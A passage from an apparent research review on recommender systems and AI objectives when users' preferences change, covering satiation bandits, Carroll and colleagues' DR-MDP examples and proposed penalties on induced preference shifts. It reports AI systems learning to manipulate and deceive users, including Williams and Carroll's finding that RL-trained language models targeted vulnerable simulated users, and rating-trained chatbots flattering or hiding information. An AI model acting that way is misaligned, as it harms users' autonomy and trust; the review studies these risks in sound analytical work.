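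Maximising ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model. The service can pick any song the listener likes even slightly and play it forever, and its total regret never exceeds a fixed number. Across many users, each person's taste converges to the song the service picked for her, so people given the same song end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

They propose aiming instead to keep the person's taste where it started. Repeating the nearest song fails, because her taste moves to that song. A random mix can work. If two songs lie 30° from her taste on opposite sides and the service plays each half the time, their pulls cancel out. With songs 60° away, the same mix fails, because any small movement towards one song makes her like it more and the other less, so the movement grows. Their guarantee also assumes that she becomes less impressionable over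 time. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a related proposal, to estimate the shift a recommender would cause and penalise it.

| Model | Effect of repeating an item she mildly likes | Effect of repeating an item she mildly dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Her taste converges to the item | Her taste converges to the item |
| Operant conditioning | Her liking rises and falls in cycles | Her liking rises and falls in cycles |
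| Hedonic adaptation | Her taste returns to its baseline | Her taste returns to its baseline |
| Jiang and colleagues | Her interest most likely grows without limit | Her interest most likely falls without limit |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Her probability of liking it approaches 1 | Her probability of liking it approaches 0 |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Her taste turns to match the item | Her taste turns to its opposite |

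Curmei and colleagues object to the model of Jiang and colleagues because nobody's interest in one kind of content grows without limit. Taken literally, this objection is weak, because $\mu$ is only a position on a scale, the click probability never exceeds 1, and Jiang and colleagues show that their results extend to a bounded scale. Curmei and colleagues also doubt any model in which a person ends up consuming one type of content almost all the time. This second objection is harder to answer. It also applies to Dean and Morgenstern's model and to mere exposure with a greedy recommender, because limiting the length of the taste vector doesn't stop it from pointing at one song forever.

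They object to how the model of Kalimeris and colleagues treats cause and effect, because it calculates a person's liking from the system's estimate of her. Resetting that estimate to zero would give her a 50% chance of liking any item, even if she had seen nothing new.

Evidence from real users is another reason for caution. According to Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, automated audits that blindly follow recommendations end up at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Studies of real users suggest that most of them reach such content by other routes, such as other websites. Like the models above, the audits simulate a user who never decides to stop.

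### Users who click less when their opinions move

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who clicks less when she notices her opinion changing. Her opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' current opinions and the recommendation. When she doesn't click, the recommendation is left out of the average. If her new opinion is further from the original than she will tolerate, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number.

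If a user has no friends, the model uses her own last opinion in place of theirs. Suppose her original opinion is 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.3 on her original opinion, 0.3 on her last one and 0.4 on the recommendation. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.57. If she tolerates a change of at most 0.5, her opinion passes that limit after two clicks and she starts clicking less.

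Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the user's probability of clicking then falls to zero in the long run, and her opinion returns to 0. The rule makes this likely because it can lower the probability of clicking but never raise it. If her tolerance were 0.6, she would never react.

When she clicks less, she enjoys less of the content. In the example, if each click is worth 1 to her, always clicking is better in the long run unless she puts less than about 36% of the weight on enjoyment and the rest on keeping her opinion. The strategy works less well when she has friends, because they keep clicking and pass the platform's influence on to her. Her opinion then ends up between her original one and theirs.

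The model assumes that the user remembers her original opinion exactly and that it keeps pulling her back. Without that pull, ignoring the platform would stop her opinion from changing further but wouldn't reverse the change.

A system built on a satiation model would also model her behaviour wrongly. As her clicks on one kind of content fell with exposure, it would treat the decline as boredom and recommend the content again after a break. It would therefore keep exposing her, at spaced intervals, to an influence she was trying to avoid.

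### The person or the platform's estimate?

A platform must estimate people's tastes from their behaviour, and it updates its estimates as data arrive. When someone's behaviour changes permanently, her taste may have changed, or the platform may have improved its estimate and started recommending content she always wanted.

Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a system can recover a person's original taste from her ratings, even though every recommendation changes her taste. The calculation assumes that the rule for how taste changes is known, but that rule is in doubt.

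In an experiment at Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week contained borderline nudity. For half of these users, they cut the score of such videos to a tenth. Each group had about 37,000 people. Over three weeks, the treated users saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This result has several possible explanations. The feedback loop may have amplified a taste that the users were better off without, the users may have been satiated, or the system may have overestimated how much they liked the videos in the first place.

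*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines the question with a larger experiment, which ran for about a week in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the score of these clips for a random 10% of users until each user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

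The campaign backfired, raising late-night use in the treated group by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% while it ran. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher after eight weeks, while total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks. The campaign directly changed at most one of a typical user's roughly 400 daily videos.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to a change in the platform's estimate of what users like. In their account, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and the error went uncorrected. When these users responded to the clips, the system updated its estimate, and the improved feed kept them watching. The formal model holds each user's taste fixed.

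To test this, they split viewing into what the platform recommended and the share of recommended videos that people watched. Recommendations shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. The share watched also rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue that if the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the gains should have been concentrated in related categories. Live-stream viewing, which the feed doesn't control, didn't change. This suggests that people hadn't simply become more attached to the app or to staying up late.

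This evidence favours the platform's estimate, but less strongly than it seems. A recommender responds to behaviour, so it would recommend more of a category whether the clips had revealed an old taste or created a new one. The slope relating celebrity content to the share watched is statistically insignificant, but that is only weak evidence that no link exists.

Some of the details don't fit either. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. Users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content should have had the most room for a corrected estimate. They did show the largest increases in that content, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

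A clip of under 30 seconds seems unlikely to change someone's preferences for two months, so a change in the estimate is still the more plausible explanation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in the users.

A platform could separate the two explanations by restoring the pre-campaign estimate for a random half of the treated users. Their extra viewing would disappear if the campaign had changed only the estimate, and continue if it had changed the users themselves. The comparison would have to use the first few days, because the system would soon relearn its post-campaign estimate. The platform could also show everyone a few videos chosen at random. If treated users watched more of the celebrity videos among them than untreated users did, their taste had changed.

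## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose a platform knew that its recommendations had turned a pop fan into a jazz fan. It would still have to decide whether to play her the pop she used to prefer or the jazz she prefers now. More data on her ratings can't settle this, because her old ratings conflict with her new ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food, so it can't obey both instructions.

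### A decision model in which the person can change

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts in rounds. In each round the system takes an action, receives a reward, and moves the world to a new state with some probability. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

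- a set of states $s$ of the world
- a set of actions $a$
- a set of reward parameters $\theta$, each standing for a condition the person can be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each $\theta$, which gives the rating that the person in that condition would give to a step from $s$ to $s'$
- a transition rule $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, which gives the probability of the next state and the person's next condition together.

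Because the transition rule covers $\theta$, an action can change the person as well as the world. Each version of her can rate any step, including steps that would happen while she was in a different condition. The model can therefore include her current rating of something she would enjoy only after changing.

A policy is optimal for a given $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward when that version of the person rates every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every $\theta$ that some policy could bring about. The designer then has to choose which version of the person rates each step. That choice turns the problem into an ordinary decision process, which standard methods can solve.

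### The choice that satiation models have already made

A rebounding bandit fits this form easily. The parameter $\theta$ is the list of the listener's satiation levels, an action plays a song, and the transition rule raises that song's level and lets the others fade. The bandit's total reward is

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the listener's condition in round $t$. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. The person rates each moment as she is at that moment, and nobody asks what she thought before or thinks afterwards. Rotting and recharging bandits use the same objective, with the number of past pulls or the delays in place of the satiation levels.

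For pizza this seems harmless. A diner wants pizza when she is hungry and not when she is full, but in either case she would agree that she won't want a second pizza straight after the first and will want pizza again tomorrow. One reward function can therefore represent her preferences throughout, with fullness as part of the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues also think satiation should generally not count as a change of reward function, although their model leaves that decision to its user.

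Treating satiation as a change of reward function creates a false conflict between a person's preferences. Suppose two identical songs have a base reward of 1, and a listener who has just heard song 1 would now rate it 0.5. If that rating applied to the whole evening, the best plan would be to play only song 2, but the same reasoning just after song 2 would favor playing only song 1. The model would be normatively ambiguous because its reward functions favor different plans, even though she only wants the songs to alternate.

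Convictions are different because people have views about who they might become. Someone who rejects a conspiracy theory usually doesn't want to come to believe it, and wouldn't count the pleasure she would get from it as a believer in its favour.

A person's preferences at different times can conflict even when the change is temporary. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has worked out, she is energised and wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. Tiredness passes much as satiation does, yet the tired Diana and the energised Diana disagree about how the trainer should treat her when she is tired. Real-time reward is safe for pizza because no such disagreement arises, not because satiation is temporary.

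### A worked example: converting Bob

Suppose that an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Carroll and colleagues give him these ratings:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a believer. Converted Bob wants it to show the material always. The case is normatively ambiguous, but real-time reward still gives a definite answer, which depends on how many rounds the system plans for:

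| Rounds | Total if it always shows them | Total if it does nothing | Better by real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | Convert Bob |
| 5 | 300 | 50 | Convert Bob |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | Convert Bob |

Original Bob only gets to rate the first round. Converted Bob rates the rest, and two rounds of his enthusiasm outweigh the objection.

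Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when her different selves all prefer inaction. Suppose someone normally rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and being influenced makes her rate everything 20 points higher. She then rates inaction 25 and influence 20, so she still prefers inaction. Over three rounds, leaving her alone earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the first influence raised her later ratings. Carroll and colleagues use a case with these numbers to argue that adding up ratings from different selves is itself an assumption.

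### How far ahead the system plans

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences a person if her reward function evolves differently than under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

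They prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive under fairly weak conditions when the horizon is long. The theorem covers finite models with two reward functions, no randomness, and a change in the person that can't be undone. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy makes the change. The proof generalizes the table about Bob. Making the change takes a fixed number of rounds and loses a fixed amount of reward, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the gain per round stays the same. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, because doing nothing changes him back, but the arithmetic is the same. A recommender whose audience's taste moves towards whatever it plays, as under mere exposure, can easily have this incentive.

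Clickbait is a counterexample to this apparent case for short horizons. Suppose a trusting reader rates an ordinary news item 5 and a clickbait item 8. After clickbait she is disillusioned and rates the next item 1 at best, and an ordinary item then restores her trust. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Carroll and colleagues.) A system that looks one visit ahead serves clickbait whenever she trusts it, so her ratings alternate between 8 and 1 and total 45 over ten visits. Ordinary news would total 50. A system that plans for two or more visits serves news, because the low rating after clickbait outweighs the gain, but if it knows which visit is the last, it serves clickbait then.

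The damage is easiest to miss when the horizon is shortest, which is partly why YouTube explored longer ones. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, such as building a habit, and to collect the resulting reward.

Influencing a person is sometimes optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one example, leaving her alone gives a reward of 1 per round, while influencing her gives -10 in each of the first two rounds and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds. In another example, it is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. A designer therefore can't remove all incentives to influence people by choosing a horizon, because one that removes some incentives may create others.

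It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by the predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction includes the video's effect on what the person watches next, even though the system appears to plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own latest data, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy a long-horizon planner would have chosen.

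### Letting one version of the person decide

Real-time reward may give a system an incentive to change people's preferences. **Initial reward** rates every round by the preferences the person had at the start. Later changes in her preferences can't raise the total, so this seems to remove the incentive.

The reluctant poet, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how optimizing for a person's initial preferences can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into a life of poetry and keep him there, although once he lives it he hates it and rates it −10 in every round. The system changes him because what he originally wanted happens to require it, not because it is rewarded for the change itself.

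Optimizing initial reward also locks in the preferences a person starts with. If Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him a believer. If he later comes to doubt the theories by chance, the system will convert him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask to stay one.

**Final reward** has the person rate the whole history as she is at the end. This is attractive because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it removes original Bob's −100, which was his only protection. Converted Bob rates every round, so the system gains from converting him even if it plans for a single round. Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can score well by flattering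 the reader or hiding information from her.

**Privileged reward** lets the designer choose the version of the person whose ratings count, such as a calm and fully informed one. The objective is sound if the designer chooses the right version, but making that choice is the whole difficulty. Choosing the ambitious Derek gives the same bad result as before.

No formula can make the choice from the ratings alone. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's. Tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100, and energised, she rates them −100 and 100. The actions have the same effects too, so any rule that looks only at this structure must treat the two cases alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. (Others would say that tired Diana has a right to her couch.)

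### Trying to keep influence out

Other objectives try to stop the system from gaining by changing people's preferences. The **natural-shift** objective rates each round by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system. This allows for growth, so it avoids some of the lock-in. It still fails with Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so it uses his ambitious preferences to rate every round. It also serves clickbait, because a reader who had never seen any would still be trusting and would rate each item 8.

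**Constrained real-time reward** is the strictest of these. The system maximises real-time reward, but only among policies under which the person's reward function evolves exactly as it would have without the system. In most of the examples, only inaction meets this condition. If $\theta$ included satiation, the rule would forbid a music service from playing any song, because each play changes how tired of it the listener is.

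**Myopic reward** counts only the current round, judged by the person's current preferences, so the system can't gain from a later change in them, but it can still reward clickbait.

### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose an eighth objective, **ParetoUD**, which allows a policy to influence a person's preferences if it meets two conditions. First, the policy must be rated at least as good as inaction under every $\theta$ that could arise, which they call unambiguous desirability (the "UD" in the name). Second, no other policy that meets the first condition may be rated better under one $\theta$ and at least as good under all the others.

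The idea extends a test from the debate on nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposes that people should approve of it both before and after.

ParetoUD does allow some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, and teaching after becoming a teacher, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. A system may therefore encourage either career, but it isn't allowed to do nothing. Diana, however, would object to every nudge when tired, so the trainer isn't allowed to nudge her at all.

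The table shows the recommendation under each objective when Bob starts out as a sceptic and Diana starts out tired. It leaves out privileged reward because the recommendation would depend on the version chosen.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert | Leave alone | News, if planning ahead | Nudge |
| Final | Convert | Push into poetry | News | Nudge |
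| Initial | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This conclusion depends on several choices in the set-up.

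### Does it depend on the no-action baseline?

Only three of the eight objectives (natural-shift, constrained and ParetoUD) use a baseline, so the failures of the other five don't depend on one. For the constrained and ParetoUD objectives, the choice of baseline can completely determine the result.

In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a simple feed ranked by upvotes would serve it, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the existing feed were instead full of clickbait, serving news would count as influence, because it would leave the reader less disillusioned than she would otherwise be, and the constrained objective would forbid it. ParetoUD would forbid it too, since the trusting reader rates clickbait higher. Both rules protect whatever the baseline is, so how good they are depends on the situation the system enters.

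### Does it depend on counting every self equally?

ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of the person that could come about, including versions that only manipulation would produce. Suppose a system could offer Bob a course on checking sources. Original Bob would welcome it, but converted Bob could block it even though he doesn't exist yet.

Excluding the versions of a person that only the system could produce would solve this, but it would also exclude the energised Diana, whose approval is the best argument for the nudge. Adding idealised versions that nobody will ever become would only increase the number of versions that can veto a choice.

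The alternative to a veto is a weighted average. Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should choose by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves. If original Bob gets a weight of $w$ and converted Bob gets $1-w$, showing the conspiracy theories scores $100-200w$ per round and doing nothing scores $110w-100$. The system should then leave Bob alone only if $w$ is above about 0.65, so with equal weights it should convert him.

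The same threshold applies to Diana. Anyone who wants the system to nudge her but not Bob has to give the tired Diana less weight than the original Bob, for a reason that comes from outside the model. Weighting also requires that a rating of 100 means the same to both versions of a person, which ParetoUD doesn't assume.

### Does it depend on the toy numbers?

Whether converting Bob increases the total real-time reward depends on the sizes of the ratings. If original Bob rated his conversion −1,000, it would increase the total only at horizons of 13 or more. If converted Bob enjoyed each round no more than original Bob enjoys being left alone, conversion would never increase the total.

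If original Bob may raise his rating to get his way when the system plans further ahead, converted Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop. The failures of initial reward and ParetoUD are less sensitive to the size of the ratings, because they depend mostly on which option each version of Bob prefers.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The claim of excessive caution is the weaker half of the conclusion, because it comes from models with only two or three actions. A real assistant can do many things that every version of its user would welcome, such as correcting a typing error. But a system with more actions can also change its user in more ways, which adds more versions of the user who can each veto an action.

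Some evidence suggests that the risk of bad influence isn't confined to toy models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would fall for these strategies.

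### Later proposals

Work on personal assistants often decides by definition which preferences count. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a system can work out a user's current preference from months of conversation. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion until he becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. The benchmark counts the later preference as correct and uses the earlier one as a distractor. This scoring rule is reasonable when a new job caused the change, but it would be a poor guide if the assistant had caused it.

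The opposite policy, holding on to old preferences, also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. In each round, the assistant closes a share $\lambda$ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and the values themselves, and pulls the user towards that estimate with strength $\alpha$. Meanwhile, the values that suit the user's circumstances drift.

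Under these equations, when a person's circumstances drift steadily, she lags $1+\alpha/\lambda$ times as far behind them with an assistant as she would without one. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the factor is five. If the assistant updates four times as fast, it is two. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt over time. However, their model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values and that people left to themselves move towards it. Bob's case is hard because neither assumption can be taken for granted.

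Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD collapses into inaction, because inaction always satisfies it. This overstates the problem. Inaction always survives the veto, but the second condition rules it out whenever something else is better for one version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. Their own proposal lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

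- Her preferences may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have been under a baseline.
- Her later self must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- The system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals and her values.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

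These limits handle the examples better than any row of the table. Derek the poet regrets what happened, so the second limit blocks the push into poetry. Bob has no regrets after his conversion, but the system has given him false beliefs, which the fourth limit forbids. Diana's trainer may nudge her if she is later glad of it and the change in her is small enough. The limits can separate Bob from Diana because they depend on whether a belief is true, which the DR-MDP leaves out.

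The pop fan who became a jazz fan is a harder case. She believes nothing false and is happy with her new taste, so mainly the first limit protects her, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify its size. They also let the baseline depend on context, so for teaching software it might be what a human tutor would have done. They concede that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path already involves harm, such as addiction. The formula also has a gap because it compares average preferences. A system that was equally likely to push a moderate person to either extreme would leave the average unchanged and use none of its allowance.

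All these proposals assume we can tell when a preference has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case around 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. Others' answers seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention.

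Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow preference changes that come from reflection and ignore noise, but that a record of choices isn't enough to tell the two apart. Under a rule like ParetoUD, a system that mistook each changed answer for a new version of the person would let answers given through inattention act as vetoes.

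## Whether these models prevent a system from exploiting adaptation

A system exploits adaptation when it uses the way people's responses change to raise engagement at the expense of reflective value. A hopeful argument says that a good model of satiation prevents this, whichever of a person's preferences ought to count:

1. Exploitation wears out its own stimulus. Someone who sees a tempting item too often stops responding to it.
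2. A planner that models this wear foresees the loss.
3. The planner will therefore hold back, because holding back earns more.

The first two premises hold in some cases, and at least one commercial success supports the argument. The third is true of any single item, but a planner can stop showing one item for a while and show another that is just as bad for the person.

### Where the argument worked

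The best evidence of adaptation comes from Google's search advertising. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. This is hard to measure because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements is much larger and fluctuates for unrelated reasons. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two designs that isolate ads blindness. In the first, two groups see different numbers of advertisements for several months, and then both see the same number. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. The second design gives results during the experiment by comparing people who have had the new treatment for weeks with people who get it for a single day. On that day, only their histories differ.

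*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click on advertisements changed with the quality of those they had already seen or clicked on. It moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, much as satiation does in a rebounding bandit under constant exposure. Google built these effects into its objective, and over two years it halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. The researchers say that both users and the business benefited.

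Other companies have seen the same pattern. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its penalties on low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

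In all these cases people eventually reacted to what they disliked, and the company ran the experiment long enough to notice. Both conditions are hard to meet. Each data point in Google's predictive model was a separate study of about three months. The measurements also describe groups, so they can help a company decide how many advertisements to show, but they can't show when a particular person has seen too many.

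Many companies optimise a substitute for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, argues that retention is too delayed and sparse to optimise directly, and instead rewards near-term behaviour that predicts it. The method raised engagement and retention in live tests. But a substitute like this rewards whatever brings people back, including habit.

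### Stimuli that don't wear out

Habits are the main exception to the first premise. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people temporary payments to use social media less. The payments had lasting effects, which suggests that using social media today makes people use it more later. Letting people limit their future screen time also reduced use substantially, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. In the researchers' economic model, self-control problems account for 31% of use. According to the Hamilton Project (2026), a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, the experiment covered roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020, when lockdowns may have made social media use unusual.

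A habit can coexist with satiation, much as liking and wanting diverged in the chatbot trial. A model that tracks only boredom would not capture the habit.

If a planner does model the habit, foresight can make exploitation worse. Suppose that item Z earns an engagement of 0.8 when it is new and that exposure raises its reward, with $\lambda = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ in the equations of a rebounding bandit. Another item always earns 1. The greedy policy never shows Z, so it never starts the habit. A planner with a long horizon accepts 0.8 in the first round to create the habit, earns 1.05 in the second, and ends up near 1.3 a round. Liu and colleagues leave rewards that rise with use, as with brand loyalty, to future work.

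### An example in which the planner knows everything

Suppose instead that the tempting item does become less engaging with repetition, and the planner knows exactly how fast. Item X, say a good documentary, always earns an engagement of 1 and has a reflective value of 1. Item Y, a report on a celebrity quarrel, earns an engagement of 1.5 when fresh but has a reflective value of 0. Y satiates as in a rebounding bandit with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

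A static model that takes Y's first reward as permanent shows Y in every round. The reward falls from 1.5 to 1, then to 0.75, and ends near 0.5, half of what X would earn. A learner that kept updating Y's average would switch to X after four showings, when that average drops below 1. The table gives the long-run results of spacing Y out and showing X in the other rounds.

| How often the system shows Y | Engagement from each showing of Y | Average engagement per round | Average reflective value per round |
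|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every second round | 1.167 | 1.083 | 0.5 |
| Every third round | 1.357 | 1.119 | 0.667 |
| Every fourth round | 1.433 | 1.108 | 0.75 |
| Never | – | 1 | 1 |

The greedy policy settles into showing Y every second round. The plan that maximizes engagement shows it every third round. This leaves the viewer better off than under either the static model or the greedy policy, but she still spends a third of her time on something she considers worthless.

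Now suppose that the catalogue has several versions of Y, about different celebrities, and that each version satiates separately.

| Versions of Y | Best plan for engagement | Average engagement per round | Average reflective value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Y, X, X | 1.119 | 0.667 |
| 2 | Y1, Y2, X | 1.238 | 0.333 |
| 3 | Y1, Y2, Y3 | 1.357 | 0 |

With three versions, the best plan is to cycle through them and never show X, because each version can add at most 0.119 per round to what X alone would earn, and cycling reaches that maximum for all three. Each version still rests for two rounds between showings, as it did when there was only one, but the viewer sees one of them every round and so gets no rest.

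Modelling satiation therefore limits how often a system repeats a stimulus, but the objective still determines which stimulus it chooses. A large video service has far more than three versions of Y. The remaining safeguards are meant to change the objective, the model or the user's part in the process.

### Penalising preference shifts

A designer can make it costly for the system to change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed such a penalty before the DR-MDP, which has the same lead author. Their method has three steps:

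1. Train a model on logs of what people saw and chose, and use it to simulate how their preferences would change under a new recommender.
2. Choose "safe" preferences for comparison. One set is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if recommendations were random, which they call natural preference shifts.
3. Score each item by adding together three ratings, from her current, initial and natural preferences.

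The test used simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, so a recommender can gain engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The table shows total ratings under each set of preferences for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
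| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices scored about zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also cut engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a company probably wouldn't consider it so.

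The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this sum, so their high sums are unsurprising. The method also passed a harder test, in which the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. The penalised version's sum was 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised version. But when the learned model was also used for scoring, the unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17. The ranking was still correct, but the harmful recommender's score had more than doubled, so a company that used such a model as a safety check could approve a recommender it should reject.

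The method requires knowing how a person's preferences would have changed without the system, which logs don't contain. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would change if she could see all content and choose freely. In practice they use random recommendations, but random picks from a catalogue full of clickbait would also change people's preferences. The method also assumes a rule for how people choose among items given their preferences.

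The penalty also preserves weaknesses people already have. In the example with X and a single Y, the viewer already had an appetite for celebrity quarrels at the start. Her initial self, who isn't yet bored, rates every showing of Y at 1.5. Under a random mix of X and Y, she would rate Y at 1 on average, the same as X. If the model counts satiation as part of her current preferences, adding up the three ratings makes it best to show Y every second round, whereas without the penalty the system would show this worthless item only every third round.

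### Satiation shared across similar items

The planner in the example could avoid X because the viewer tired of each version of Y separately. If one quarrel made her equally tired of all quarrels, having three versions would be no better than having one, and the best plan would again show X in two rounds out of three. If each version tired her of the other two half as much as of itself, cycling through the three would yield only 0.929 a round, compared with 1.163 for showing X every other round and rotating the versions in between.

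Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, calculate the overlap from the items' features. If $a_t$ lists the features of the item in round $t$ and $\theta$ is the person's taste, the expected reward is

$$a_t^\top\Bigl(I + \sum_{s=1}^{m} a_{t-s}a_{t-s}^\top\Bigr)^{\kappa}\theta.$$

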